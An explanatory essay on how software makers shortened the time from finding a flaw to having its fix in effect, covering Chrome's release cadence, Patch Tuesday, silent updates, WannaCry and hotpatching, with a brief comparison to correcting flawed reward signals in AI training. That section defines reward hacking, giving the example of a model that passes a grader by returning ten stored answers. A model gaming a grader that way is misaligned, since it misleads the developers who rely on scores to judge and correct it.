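# Automatic updates and rapid release cycles: how software defenders shortened correction time, and how AI developers' control over reward revisions compares

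## How a software fix reaches its users, and where the time goes

A software update is a new version of a program, or part of one, that its maker sends out to replace the copy people already have. Some updates add features, and others fix vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a vulnerability. Attackers can keep using an exploit long after the maker has written a fix, because the fix protects a machine only once it is running there. Correction time is the time from finding a flaw to having the fix in effect. Software makers have spent two decades shortening it by releasing updates often, installing them in the background and fixing flaws on their own servers.

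AI developers also have flaws to repair, because they train models on scores that only approximate what they want. When a score is flawed, they must find the flaw, correct it and put the corrected version into training. Describing the software case first makes it easier to judge how fast they can do this and how much of the delay they control.

### One flaw in Chrome

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), by the Chrome security team, divides the life of a security bug into five stages. Someone finds the bug, and someone triages it, which means deciding whether the report is genuine, how serious the bug is and who should deal with it. A developer then fixes it, Google releases a version of Chrome with the fix, and the browser restarts to run the new version.

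That account dates from July 2026. A flaw from the following month, listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2026-85046, went through all five stages, and most of the dates are known. It was in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The researcher Salvatore Gulizia reported it on 4 August and earned a $1,000 bounty, according to Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (2026).

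A software maker can't control when its flaws are found, or by whom, the way it controls its release schedule. It can search harder, as Google does. In early 2026 one of Google's AI agents found a Chrome bug that had gone unnoticed for more than 13 years. But outsiders search too, and some of them are attackers. The security researcher Eric Rescorla modeled the difference this makes in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*. In his model, if a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw first, attacks begin only when the maker announces the flaw and releases the fix. If an attacker finds it first, a small group exploits it privately before the maker knows it exists. The cost of intrusions then rises from C_pub, the cost of public exploitation, to C_priv + C_pub, where C_priv is the cost of the private exploitation. Faster triage or faster releases don't reduce C_priv, because the maker doesn't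 yet have a report to triage.

The software's maker triages and fixes the bug. Google's triage system, now largely automated, discards spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the bug, estimates its severity and sends it to the developer responsible for that code. A person used to need between five minutes and half an hour or more for each report, which adds up as reports increase. By March 2026, Google had already received more Chrome bug reports that year than in all of 2025. AI agents now also draft candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities, and developers review them. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. For CVE-2026-85046, triage and fixing took three days in total, ending on 7 August when a developer committed the fix to Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome.

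The fix reached the general stable release on 3 September, 27 days after it appeared in the public source code, according to the security company Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026). During that time anyone could read the fix, and a skilled reader could use it to work out the flaw. Proofpoint saw the first attacks on 28 August, from a group it links to the Chinese state, and several other espionage groups joined in within days. Proofpoint thinks whoever built the exploit probably worked from the public patches.

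This seems inconsistent with Google's figure of one to two days for triage, fixing, testing and release together. According to the same account, though, a fix in the main code typically takes "weeks" to reach the Stable channel, the version that the vast majority of people run, and Google merges some fixes into that version directly, depending on severity. Presumably the one-to-two-day figure describes the urgent ones. CVE-2026-85046 is a single case that drew attention because it went badly, so it is a poor guide to what is typical. Still, it had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and its fix took the slower route to Stable.

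Users mostly control the last stage. Chrome downloads the new version in the background, but the old version keeps running until the browser restarts, and people put off restarting because they are in the middle of something. In a company, an administrator can set a policy that escalates from a reminder to a forced restart. Google also affects the timing, because it decides how fast to offer the update. Help Net Security reported that the fixed version released on 3 September would reach users over the following days and weeks.

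### Zero-days, n-days and two kinds of gap

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is available. An n-day is a vulnerability with a fix that is not yet in effect everywhere. CVE-2026-85046 is a borderline case that some security professionals have classified as a zero-day and others as an n-day.

*Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review of zero-days (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it "before a patch was made publicly available". The source code of this patch was public three weeks before the first attacks that Proofpoint saw, so the flaw, if the definition is read literally, was an n-day. The Chrome team also uses "N-day" for attacks of this kind. But ordinary users couldn't install the fix until 3 September, and Proofpoint calls the flaw a "patch-gap" zero-day. That label fits fairly well, because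 attackers could already study the fix, as with an n-day, while users had nothing to install, as with a zero-day.

The Chrome team uses "patch gap" to mean the time between a fix appearing in public source code and its shipping to ordinary users. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability-research team Project Zero, points out that many people use the phrase for the time between a fix's release and the user installing it. A clearer name for that later wait is the deployment delay, which runs from a fix's release until it takes effect on a given machine. The distinction matters because different people can shorten the two. Google could have closed the patch gap on CVE-2026-85046 by shipping the fix sooner, but it can close the deployment delay only by persuading users to restart or by making restarts unnecessary.

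Willis adds a delay that Chrome's five stages leave out because Chrome's maker both writes and ships most of its fixes. Much software contains parts from other suppliers. When a chip maker corrects its driver, the makers of phones that use the chip still have to build the correction into their own products. The fix protects no users during this wait, which Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". Browsers that other companies build from Chromium, such as Microsoft's Edge, depend on an upstream supplier in the same way.

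### Writing the patch is usually the shorter delay

In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues separate the patching delay, which runs from public disclosure of a flaw to the release of a patch, from the deployment delay that follows. They tracked 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular Windows programs, using five years of data from 8.4 million machines. For 77% of the vulnerabilities, patching began within a week before or after disclosure. It typically took 45 days for half of the vulnerable machines to get the patch.

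The same imbalance appears in a model by two Georgetown University researchers, Lohn and Jackson, in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022). In their data, 78% of vulnerabilities already had a patch when they became public. For the rest, they fitted a curve to the time developers took to produce one, with a median of about ten days. They assumed that deployment was much slower, with half of machines patched after 100 days. They then multiplied the share of machines still unpatched by the chance that an exploit exists to estimate the share open to attack. For flaws that became public before a patch existed, that share peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year.

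In the model, writing patches instantly helped only a little. Deploying them five times faster helped more, and it still helped when attackers were assumed to write exploits instantly. The model treats the speed of patching and the speed of exploitation as independent, which they may not be, and its authors don't offer the numbers as projections. But faster deployment will probably remain the more useful improvement as long as deployment takes months and writing a patch takes days.

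### Two formulas

If a software maker releases updates every T days and a fix becomes ready at a random moment between two releases, every wait from 0 to T days is equally likely. The average wait is therefore T/2, which is two weeks on a four-week schedule and three and a half days on a weekly one.

The release schedule causes only part of the wait. A fix may also miss releases because it needs testing or because nobody judged it urgent. Google described weekly security updates in July 2026. On a weekly schedule, a fix that was ready to ship would wait at most seven days, so most of the 27-day patch gap on CVE-2026-85046 must have had other causes.

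The second formula covers deployment. If each machine that still lacks the fix has the same chance of getting it on any given day, then the number of such machines shrinks by a constant proportion daily, just as a radioactive substance decays. The share of machines fixed t days after release is

1 − e^(−βt)

where β is the daily rate. The half-life, the time in which half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the fix, is ln 2/β, or about 0.69 divided by the rate.

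Two historical rates show how widely the results can vary. For *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) probed 891 web servers several times a day after the July 2002 announcement of a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and found a rate of 0.11 a day. The rate Lohn and Jackson assumed was much slower, at 1/144 a day.

| | β = 0.11 a day | β = 1/144 a day |
|---|---|---|
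| Half-life | 6.3 days | 100 days |
| Fixed by day 7 | 54% | 5% |
| Fixed by day 30 | 96% | 19% |
| Fixed by day 90 | more than 99.9% | 46% |
| Time to reach 90% | 21 days | 332 days |

The average deployment delay under the second formula is 1/β, so the average time from a finished fix to a protected machine is T/2 + 1/β. Releasing more often therefore helps mainly where people, or their machines, install updates promptly. A maker that moves from four-week to two-week releases saves seven days on average. At the fast deployment rate, that cuts the average time from about 23 days to 16, or by nearly a third. At the slow rate, it cuts the time from 158 days to 151, or by about 4%.

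Both rates need qualification. The 100-day half-life is a modelling baseline that Lohn and Jackson drew from the data of Nappa and colleagues, whose own typical figure was the 45 days mentioned above. A 45-day half-life would put 37% of machines on the fix by day 30 instead of 19%. The fast rate has a more serious problem. Rescorla fitted the curve 36e^(−0.11t) + 60 to the percentage of servers still vulnerable, and the 60 never decays. The figure of 96% by day 30 therefore applies only to servers whose administrators were going to act in that first wave. Of all the servers in the study, 60% were still vulnerable on day 27.

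Many of the remaining administrators acted later, after a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine) began using the flaw in September. Rescorla concluded that people fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who patch when they hear of a flaw, those who patch when they hear of an exploit, and those who don't patch. Patching also depended on who controlled the servers. Of the servers in groups of one to four, 71% were still vulnerable on day 27, compared with 15% of the 69 servers at Verio, a large hosting company. Alabanza, another hosting company, had fixed none of its servers by then, but fixed all of them after the worm appeared.

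Real patching curves tend to have longer tails than the exponential formula predicts, because machines with attentive owners get patched first and the rest are slower. Nappa and colleagues found that Chrome, the fastest of the ten programs they studied, took 246 days to reach 90% of vulnerable machines. An exponential curve through that point would reach 95% on day 320, but Chrome took 447 days.

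Part of that tail consists of copies that people installed and forgot. Some machines become vulnerable again when a user installs an older version or a printer driver that includes an old document reader. Nappa and colleagues counted machines as patched once the fix was installed and did not try to establish when users restarted their programs, so some of those machines may still have been running the old code.

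### The corresponding terms in AI training

AI developers usually cannot directly measure what they want from a model, such as honest answers or sound code, so they train it on a measurable proxy. The proxy may be a reward model, a model trained on human or AI judgments to score another model's outputs during training. The score may instead come from a training environment, a set of tasks and tools in which a model practises. A grader, which may be a test, program or model, scores each attempt in that environment.

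Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what was intended. For example, if a grader checks a program against ten fixed test cases, a model can get full marks by writing a program that only returns the ten stored answers.

Developers may hope to manage imperfect proxies by fixing each flaw as they find it, but this depends on fixing flaws quickly. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so each round under a flawed grader moves the model further towards the exploit. A fix after a few rounds leaves little to undo, but after many rounds the corrected score applies to a model that the old score has already shaped. Similarly, patching a server closes the hole but does not remove an intruder who got in the week before.

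## How often fixes are released

Most software makers collect finished fixes and release them in batches instead of releasing each one as soon as it is ready. Testing one combined update takes less work than testing each fix separately. Batching also leaves time for backporting, which means adapting a fix written for the newest code to the older version that people are running. Companies with thousands of machines also like to know when updates will come so that they can plan testing and restarts. The drawback is that users remain unprotected by a finished fix until its batch is released.

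### Patch Tuesday

Since October 2003 Microsoft has released its security patches on the second Tuesday of each month, which administrators call Patch Tuesday. Duebendorfer and Frei write in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* that corporate customers had pressed software makers for predictable dates because the number of patches was growing and the customers' systems were complicated to update.

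Second Tuesdays are four or five weeks apart. A fix that becomes ready at a random moment waits about 15 days on average, and one that just misses a release can wait five weeks. Microsoft makes exceptions for emergencies. On 17 December 2008, eight days after that month's Patch Tuesday, it released a fix for a flaw in its Internet Explorer browser that attackers had reportedly used to infect more than two million computers. Under the regular schedule, users would have waited another 27 days for the fix.

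Duebendorfer of Google and Frei of the Swiss university ETH Zurich objected in 2009 that fixed schedules mainly benefit large companies. Those companies are usually better protected than individual users, who have to wait just as long. They suggested that software makers keep the schedule for less exposed software but release browser and plug-in fixes as soon as they are ready, because attackers target these programs most.

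Releasing patches on a fixed day is reasonable because attackers can study a patch once Microsoft releases it, so a company that can only install updates once a month is worse off if patches appear on unpredictable days. Windows is also closed-source, so outsiders can't read a fix while it waits at Microsoft. But that secrecy doesn't help when someone else already knows about the flaw. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* that attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws in the October 2026 release and that two others were public knowledge.

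Microsoft kept its monthly schedule in 2026 even as the batches grew much larger. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures of 570 vulnerabilities fixed in July, about 620 in August and roughly 972 in September. October's total was 1,411, more than in all of 2025, and Muncaster attributes the surge to Microsoft's use of AI to find and fix flaws. *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) reports that the November release, with about 1,090 fixes, came out on the 10th, again the second Tuesday.

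In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (May 2026), Microsoft kept its monthly release date for software that customers run on their own machines, but warned them to expect more frequent urgent updates between those monthly releases. It updates its cloud services continuously.

Batches of this size are hard on the people who install them. In a survey by the security firm Socura, 22% of British chief information security officers had called in sick or booked holiday to avoid Patch Tuesday. Weekly releases would have split October's fixes into batches of about 350, but given those officers four deadlines a month instead of one.

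### Chrome's two schedules

Chrome has one schedule for new features and another for security fixes. Major versions, which Google calls milestones, follow the feature schedule. Google released a milestone every six weeks from 2010 and every four weeks from 2021, according to *Google puts Chrome updates on the fast track with its newest release* (Keverenge, 2026). It switched to every two weeks on 8 September 2026, with Chrome 153.

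Between milestones, Google releases smaller updates with security fixes, at first every two weeks and weekly since 2023. In July 2026 it was piloting two a week. Faster milestones make the version number go up twice as fast, but because of these smaller updates they don't necessarily mean more Chrome releases, as Brinkmann (2026) pointed out.

Google has more reason to release fixes quickly than Microsoft has with Windows, because anyone can read Chromium's source code, including security fixes that haven't shipped. Google accepts this partly because people who run pre-release versions test the fixes and sometimes report crashes before the fixes reach everyone else.

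When it introduced weekly updates in 2023, Google published two averages for Chrome's patch gap. The gap had been 35 days before Chrome 77 and around 15 days once security updates came fortnightly. Google expected weekly updates to save another 3.5 days. (It dated the fortnightly updates to 2020, but Chrome 77 came out in September 2019.)

Google's predicted saving matches the T/2 formula exactly. The average wait is 7 days with releases every 14 days and 3.5 days with releases every 7, a saving of 3.5 days. Google therefore seems to have calculated its figure from the schedule, which is valid as long as nothing else in the process changes. By the same formula, going from one release a week to two saves only 1.75 days.

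| Security releases | Average wait for the next release | Average patch gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before Chrome 77 | not on a fortnightly schedule | 35 days, reported |
| Every two weeks | 7 days | about 15 days, reported |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | about 11.5 days, predicted |
| Twice a week | 1.75 days | about 9.75 days, predicted |

The predictions assume that the rest of the gap stays the same. Waiting for the next release accounts for only about 7 of the 15 days under the fortnightly schedule. The other 8 presumably went on verifying the fix, deciding whether to backport it and doing so. If that work took just as long, even daily releases would leave a gap of about 8.5 days, so Google now has more to gain from speeding it up than from releasing more often.

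Google's 2026 announcements of faster releases don't include a newer average, so the 11.5 days is still a prediction. The gap for CVE-2026-85046, the V8 flaw that attackers exploited that August, was 27 days, more than twice as long, but one case isn't enough to show that the average is wrong.

### Why a fix can take weeks or days

Whether a fix takes weeks or days to reach ordinary users depends on which of two routes it follows.

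A fix ordinarily goes into the main code and ships with the next milestone. Some weeks before each milestone, Google splits off a copy of the main code, called a branch, and stabilizes it for release. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) gives the planned dates for Chrome 153 under the old four-week schedule and the new two-week one. Under the four-week schedule, Google would have created the branch on 24 August and released it on 22 September, 29 days later. Under the two-week schedule, it planned to create the branch on 17 August and release it on 8 September, 22 days later.

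A fix also has to wait for the next branch, on average 14 days under the old schedule and 7 under the new one. The average total time therefore fell from about 43 days to about 29. This two-week reduction is far larger than a second weekly security release can offer, but it applies to the fixes that Google considered least urgent.

Google merges severe fixes directly into the branch that users already have, so they can go out with the next security update. The wait for a weekly update averages 3.5 days, which is already longer than Google's figure of one to two days from triage to release. Unless that figure leaves out the wait, it probably applies to emergencies, when Google ships an unscheduled update because attackers are already using a flaw.

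The faster route can save little time when a merge comes late, as with CVE-2026-85046. The fix entered the main code on 7 August, in time for the branch planned for 17 August. On the planned dates, it would have reached everyone with Chrome 153 on 8 September without urgent treatment. Instead, it reached the general stable release on 3 September, five days earlier.

### More bugs, and more fixes waiting in public

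Google made these changes while AI was finding Chrome bugs much faster than people had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) attributed a rise in security bugs to AI models' growing skill at finding them. Chrome 149 and 150 contained 1,072 security fixes, an average of 536 per milestone, compared with fewer than 47 per milestone across the previous 23. One release in late July contained 370 fixes and brought the year's total above 1,800, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*.

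Finding and fixing more bugs makes Chrome safer in the end, but it also leaves more fixes in the public code before users have them. The number waiting at any moment is roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the patch gap in days. With a gap of 11.5 days, about 19 fixes would be waiting at a rate of 47 per four-week milestone, and about 220 at a rate of 536. Google would have to cut the gap to about one day to get back to 19.

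This calculation is rough, because many of the bugs would be useless to an attacker and minor fixes that take the ordinary route wait longer than 11.5 days. Still, it explains why a schedule that seemed fast in 2023 no longer did in 2026. An attacker needs only one useful bug, and AI can help attackers read the fixes as well as help defenders write them.

A shorter cycle should also make the extra fixes easier to backport, because the newest code has had less time to diverge from the released version. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, cite the growing volume of patches as a reason for the two-week schedule and expect it to make managing security fixes "significantly simpler".

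### Firefox, Edge and Brave

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also had finished fixes waiting for a release date. Until May 2026, it released a major version every four weeks, with one smaller update, or dot release, scheduled in the middle. In practice it was already shipping more than one dot release, because urgent fixes couldn't wait. *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) reported that some other finished fixes waited weeks, and announced a scheduled dot release for every week without a major version. Mozilla could skip a week if it had nothing worth shipping or had doubts about quality.

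The next version, Firefox 152, still needed as many as six dot releases. Mozilla therefore began releasing a major version every two weeks, starting with Firefox 155 on 1 September, a week before Chrome did the same. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) presents the change mostly as a way to make releases more predictable. Mozilla doesn't plan to produce twice as many features, and it expects to need fewer dot releases.

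TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule* (2026) reports that Mozilla director Sylvestre Ledru described the change as an "experiment". The experiment was still running in October, when Mozilla's *Milestones and key data for Firefox 160* listed two-week cycles and a release date of 10 November.

Microsoft Edge and Brave have a different reason to keep up, because both depend on Chromium's code but Google can't ship fixes to their users. If another Chromium browser gets a fix two weeks after Chrome, attackers have those two weeks to exploit the flaw in that browser. Mason and Ravichandran list Microsoft, Brave and Mozilla among those adopting the faster schedule.

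Microsoft now updates its browser on a fast schedule and Windows on a monthly one, which is close to what Duebendorfer and Frei recommended in 2009.

### Whether faster releases are worse ones

When Google halved the interval between Chrome releases, it cut beta testing, the public test stage, by only about a quarter. The planned time between a version's first beta and its full release fell from 27 days to 20. Testing time didn't halve because Google works on several versions at once. Chrome 154, for example, was already in beta when Chrome 153 came out.

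Each version also contains fewer changes, so developers have fewer to check when something breaks. This is Google's main argument that quality won't suffer. It is plausible, but a smaller release only makes a fault easier to trace, not easier to notice during a shorter test.

*Moving Targets* (Clark et al., 2014) examined how rapid releases affected Firefox's security after the browser first adopted them. The study compared the rapid versions with the Extended Support Release, a slower edition for organizations, and did not find a higher rate of vulnerabilities in the rapid versions. The comparison is a good one because both editions come from the same code and developers. But Firefox then released a new rapid version every six weeks, so the result is only weak evidence about releasing every two weeks.

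Mozilla has changed its safeguards as it has sped up its releases. When it moved to a four-week release cycle, it planned more frequent beta builds and gradual rollouts of risky features, which it could switch off remotely (Mozilla, *Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle*, 2019). In February 2026 it dropped the "soft freeze", a period at the end of each cycle when developers were supposed to be cautious about changing Nightly, the earliest test version. Developers had treated the freeze more strictly than Mozilla intended, and they hesitated because they weren't sure when it began or ended. Mozilla announced a revised beta schedule at the same time to protect its ability to judge whether a version was stable (VanderMeulen, *Nightly soft freeze discontinuation and updated Beta schedule starting with Firefox 149*, 2026).

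Frequent releases also make more work for people who don't write code. Support questions rise by an average of 30% in the first ten days after a Firefox release, many of them about crashes, lost data or buttons that have moved. A release every 14 days leaves only four quieter days before the next one. Mozilla relies on volunteers to answer questions and translate help pages, and it warned them that burnout was "a real risk" once the quiet periods got shorter.

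Organizations that find two weeks too fast can use Chrome's Extended Stable channel, introduced in 2021, which still gets new features only every eight weeks. In July 2026 Google recommended the channel for highly sensitive environments where staff must vet every change, but in September it called the two-week version the most secure choice and said most company users should have it. An organization with a good reason to vet its software may still prefer Extended Stable, but it will be running older code, and Google has to backport fixes to a version further behind the current one.

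## Automatic installation on browsers and operating systems

Once a fix is released, the deployment delay depends on what happens on each user's machine. Duebendorfer and Frei divide the update process into four steps. The machine detects that an update exists, downloads it, installs it by changing the files on disk, and applies it by running the changed program. If a step requires user action, some users will do it late or never.

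### Who did what in 2009

In April 2009 the five most popular browsers each handled the steps differently.

| Browser | Discover | Download | Install | Apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | every five hours | automatic | automatic, while the browser runs | next browser start |
| Firefox | automatic, unless turned off | automatic by default | one click, and the browser closes | restart after installing |
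| Internet Explorer | daily or weekly, through Windows | automatic if the user allows it | automatic if the user allows it | next browser start |
| Safari | daily, weekly or monthly, through Mac OS X | user agrees, with an automatic option for important updates | user agrees | next browser start |
| Opera | weekly | user fetches it from Opera's website | user installs the browser again | next browser start |

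Only Chrome discovered, downloaded and installed updates in the background without involving the user at all. These are called silent updates, and at the time Google gave users no way to turn them off. Internet Explorer was nearly as automatic for people who kept Microsoft's recommended setting, but Windows also let them choose to approve each installation, to be notified of updates without downloading them, or to turn automatic updates off. Opera's users had to make about ten decisions per update, such as where to install the program and whether to accept the license.

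Even finding out about an update takes time, because the browser has to check for one. Firewalls and similar protections often block outside servers from contacting a user's computer, so browser makers can't simply push updates out. As with release intervals, the average wait is half the time between checks, which is two and a half hours for Chrome and three and a half days for Opera. Google also deliberately held back some Chrome updates. Its servers reported a new version to only a proportion of the browsers that checked, and Google set that proportion for each release to control how fast it spread.

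None of the five could apply an update to a browser that was already running. In 2009 Chrome didn't suggest a restart, so a user could run an old version for weeks with the new one already on the disk.

### Three weeks of browser traffic

A browser sends its name and version number to every website it visits. Duebendorfer and Frei used this information to measure updating from the logs of Google's web servers. They counted each browser once a day, using a cookie to exclude repeat visits, and calculated what share of that day's users had the newest version. They tracked this share for 21 days after each of the browser's four latest releases. They left out jumps between major versions, which people are slower to accept, and Internet Explorer, which didn't report its minor version.

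Twenty-one days after coming out, the release with the highest uptake for each browser had reached 97% of active users for Chrome, 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Uptake was lower for browsers that required users to do more to update.

Firefox, however, was ahead of Chrome for the first five days. Duebendorfer and Frei think this was because Firefox checked for updates often and its prompt was hard to ignore, so people who were willing to update did so at once. Chrome's update reached more people in the end, but it took effect only after they closed the browser. Duebendorfer and Frei suggested that Google add a gentle reminder to restart.

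Safari 3.2.1 also required Macs to have a recent operating-system update already installed, and it reached only 33% of users by day 21. The 53% figure is for an earlier version without that requirement.

The paper recommends updating software that Google, Duebendorfer's employer, had just released for anyone to use. Chrome had also been out of beta for only a few months, and people installing it for the first time automatically got the newest version, which would have raised the share of its users who were up to date. These are reasons to be cautious about Chrome's 12-point lead over Firefox, but they are unlikely to account for its 73-point lead over Opera.

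Many of the 3% of Chrome users who still had an old version had probably not restarted the browser. Some were on machines in internet cafés and test labs that load the same stored copy of the browser at every start, which undoes any update. Others had firewalls that blocked updates or had deleted the updater.

### Windows Update in 2006

Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default in August 2004, with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. *Planet Scale Software Updates* (Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2006) described how the system was working, using records of requests from almost 300 million computers.

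Each computer checked Microsoft's servers for updates at random intervals of 18 to 22 hours, or soon after starting up if it had missed a check. A computer that was always on therefore waited an average of about ten hours for a new patch. By one estimate, though, only about 20% of computers were always on. The rest couldn't get a patch while they were switched off, however fast the servers were.

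About 150 million internet addresses contacted Microsoft's update servers over three days in January 2006, roughly 80% of them on the first day. Nappa and colleagues cite this as 80% of users receiving a patch within 24 hours, but the data don't show that. A computer that checks for an update doesn't necessarily install one, and the three days began on 4 January, the day before Microsoft released the patch. The paper they cite also reports that fewer than 20% of users still needed the new patch by the end of the second day, which is better evidence of fast uptake.

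Gkantsidis and colleagues also found that more than 90% of the users they observed had every earlier security patch. However, they could observe only computers that contacted the update servers, which computers with automatic updates turned off would seldom do, so the share among all Windows users must have been lower. The share of up-to-date users also varied by country. When Microsoft patched one Windows file in June 2005, about 90% of users in the United States and Japan already had the previous version, compared with 50–70% in China and France.

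Nappa and colleagues contrast the 90% with a figure of under 5% before automatic updates became the default. The two figures come from very different groups of people, so they cannot be compared directly. The lower figure comes from about 70,000 addresses that downloaded Service Pack 2 from a single server, mostly in the days after its release. The files they requested showed which version of Windows they were updating from. Fewer than 5% had all the recent patches, and 60% were still on the original 2001 edition of Windows XP.

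These people had downloaded the service pack by hand. Someone whose computer already updated itself had less reason to do that, so the sample probably missed many of the best-patched machines. Automatic updates almost certainly made a large difference, but nobody measured it well enough to claim a jump from 5% to 90%.

### Copies that nobody uses

Nappa and colleagues examined the files of ten Windows programs on users' machines, rather than the traffic those machines sent, and got much less encouraging results. Silent updates took a median of 27 days to patch half of the vulnerable machines, about a third less than the median of 41 days for manual updates.

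| Days to patch half of vulnerable machines | Manual | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| All ten programs | 41 | 27 |
| Firefox | 26 | 20 |
| Adobe Reader | 97 | 62 |
| Adobe Flash Player | 158 | 107 |

The comparison is mostly between older and newer versions of the same programs, so other changes over those years may have contributed. Firefox got silent updates in August 2012, so the data include only about four months in which to judge them.

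Attentive users patched faster than silent updates did. On machines with software that suggested the owner was a security analyst, half of the vulnerable copies had the patch within 18 days, even though most of the updates were manual. The study included only 369 such machines, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The contrast is sharpest for Chrome. Duebendorfer and Frei's figure of 97% after 21 days seems to conflict with Nappa and colleagues' finding that a patch took 447 days to reach 95% of vulnerable installations.

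Both can be true, because the two studies counted different things. Suppose 100 machines have a browser installed, and on 15 of them nobody opens it and the updater no longer works. If 97% of the other 85 update within three weeks, a website's logs will show 97% on the new version, because the unused copies never visit the website. A scan of all 100 disks will find the new version on about 82.

Nappa and colleagues think unused copies are the main reason for the difference, though this explains less about Chrome than about other programs. Google's updater keeps checking even when Chrome is closed, so a forgotten copy should still get updates. The copies that stayed vulnerable for a year were probably on machines that people rarely switched on, or where someone had blocked or removed the updater. The speed of Chrome's updates also varied a lot. One reached 90% of vulnerable machines in 52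 days, and another took about four times as long.

Shared code makes it even harder to know whether a machine is safe. Half of the machines in the study had two copies of the code for playing Flash videos, one in a browser plug-in and one in Adobe Air, a system for running web applications on the desktop. Updating the plug-in did not update the copy in Air. For 80 flaws in code that two programs shared, the two patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median gap of 11 days. A user who installed the first patch might reasonably believe the problem was gone.

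For an attack through a web page, the share of active browsers is the better measure of risk, since the page can only attack the browser that opens it. But Nappa and colleagues showed that attackers could also exploit old copies, for example by sending a video file that opened in the outdated Air copy. They also built a Firefox add-on that replaced the current version of an Adobe Reader file with an old one from elsewhere on the disk, and then exploited the old one. They recommended that updaters search the whole disk for vulnerable copies.

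### Windows 10 and the people who didn't want updates

After an earlier study of browser versions in 2008, Duebendorfer and Frei received many messages from users explaining why they preferred not to update. Updates interrupted their work, sometimes in the middle of a public presentation, or made them wait while the browser was closed. Some updates broke things or changed an interface that people liked, and users had no guarantee that they could undo an update.

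When Microsoft released Windows 10 in July 2015, it took away most of users' choice about updates. The Home edition downloaded and installed them automatically and had no setting to turn them off. The Pro and Enterprise editions let people postpone new features for some months, but Microsoft still expected those machines to stay up to date.

Users complained most about restarts, which could interrupt their work or close programs left running overnight. Some avoided them by disabling the update service or marking their home internet connection as metered, which stopped Windows from downloading most updates. Someone who did this to avoid one badly timed restart could go without security fixes long afterward.

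Microsoft gradually gave users back some control over the timing of updates. In August 2016 it let them set "active hours" in which Windows wouldn't restart on its own. In April 2017 it allowed the business and education editions to pause updates for up to 35 days. In May 2019 it let home users pause updates too, seven days at a time. It also stopped installing big feature updates on their machines without asking, unless their version of Windows was close to losing support.

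After 35 days, Windows had to install the waiting updates before the user could pause again. A user could therefore delay a fix, but had to do so deliberately and couldn't easily forget about it for years. That seems a sensible compromise if annoyed users would otherwise disable updates altogether.

Companies get more control than this. Microsoft's *Windows news you can use* (2026) describes how administrators can set maintenance windows, the hours for installing updates and restarting critical machines, and choose automatic or manual approval for several kinds of update.

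### WannaCry

In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected Windows machines that hadn't installed an available patch. It exploited a flaw in how Windows shared files over a network. Microsoft had released a patch for supported versions on 14 March. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit, which the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed. WannaCry began spreading on 12 May, 59 days after the patch.

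The worm encrypted files and demanded a ransom, and one unpatched computer could expose the others on its network. Europol estimated that it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and hospitals canceled thousands of appointments.

The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the infected computers it saw were running Windows 7. Microsoft still supported that version, and its users could have installed the March patch. Many early reports had blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014 and for which it rushed out a patch after the attack began.

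A delay of 59 days was not unusual. If the number of unpatched machines halved every 45 days, about 40% of machines would still have lacked the patch when WannaCry appeared. That rate comes from the applications Nappa and colleagues studied, so it is only a rough guide to Windows. But it suggests that the worm didn't depend on exceptionally careless victims.

Hardly any of the machines that WannaCry infected ran Windows 10, but that doesn't prove the system's compulsory updates worked, because the worm's exploit was built for older versions and wouldn't have worked on Windows 10 anyway. Comparing Windows 7 machines with and without the March patch is a better test, since the patch fixed the vulnerability that the worm used to spread.

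### Why Windows needs to restart

As with Chrome, an installed Windows update gives no protection while the old code is still running. Iyigun (2021), in *Hotpatching on Windows*, explains why replacing that code usually requires restarting the whole machine. Windows can't swap out a file while programs are running the code in it, and some parts of Windows are always running. If any fix in a monthly update changes one of those parts, the whole update needs a restart.

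A hotpatch is a fix that takes effect in running software without a restart. It works on individual functions, the small blocks of code that make up a program. Suppose function A has a flaw and calls function B, which is fine. Microsoft sends out a file containing a corrected A, and Windows then does the following:

1. It loads the corrected A into memory next to the running program.
2. It connects the corrected A to the original B and to the data the program is already using.
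3. It replaces one instruction at the start of the old A with a jump that leads to the corrected version.

The next time the program calls function A, it jumps from the old version to the corrected one and continues as usual. Windows saves the instruction it replaced, so it can undo the patch.

Microsoft can hotpatch a function only if the corrected version accepts the same kinds of input and returns the same kind of result as the old one, because the rest of the program still relies on both. Each hotpatch also fits only one exact version of a file, so Windows checks the file's checksum and timestamp before applying it.

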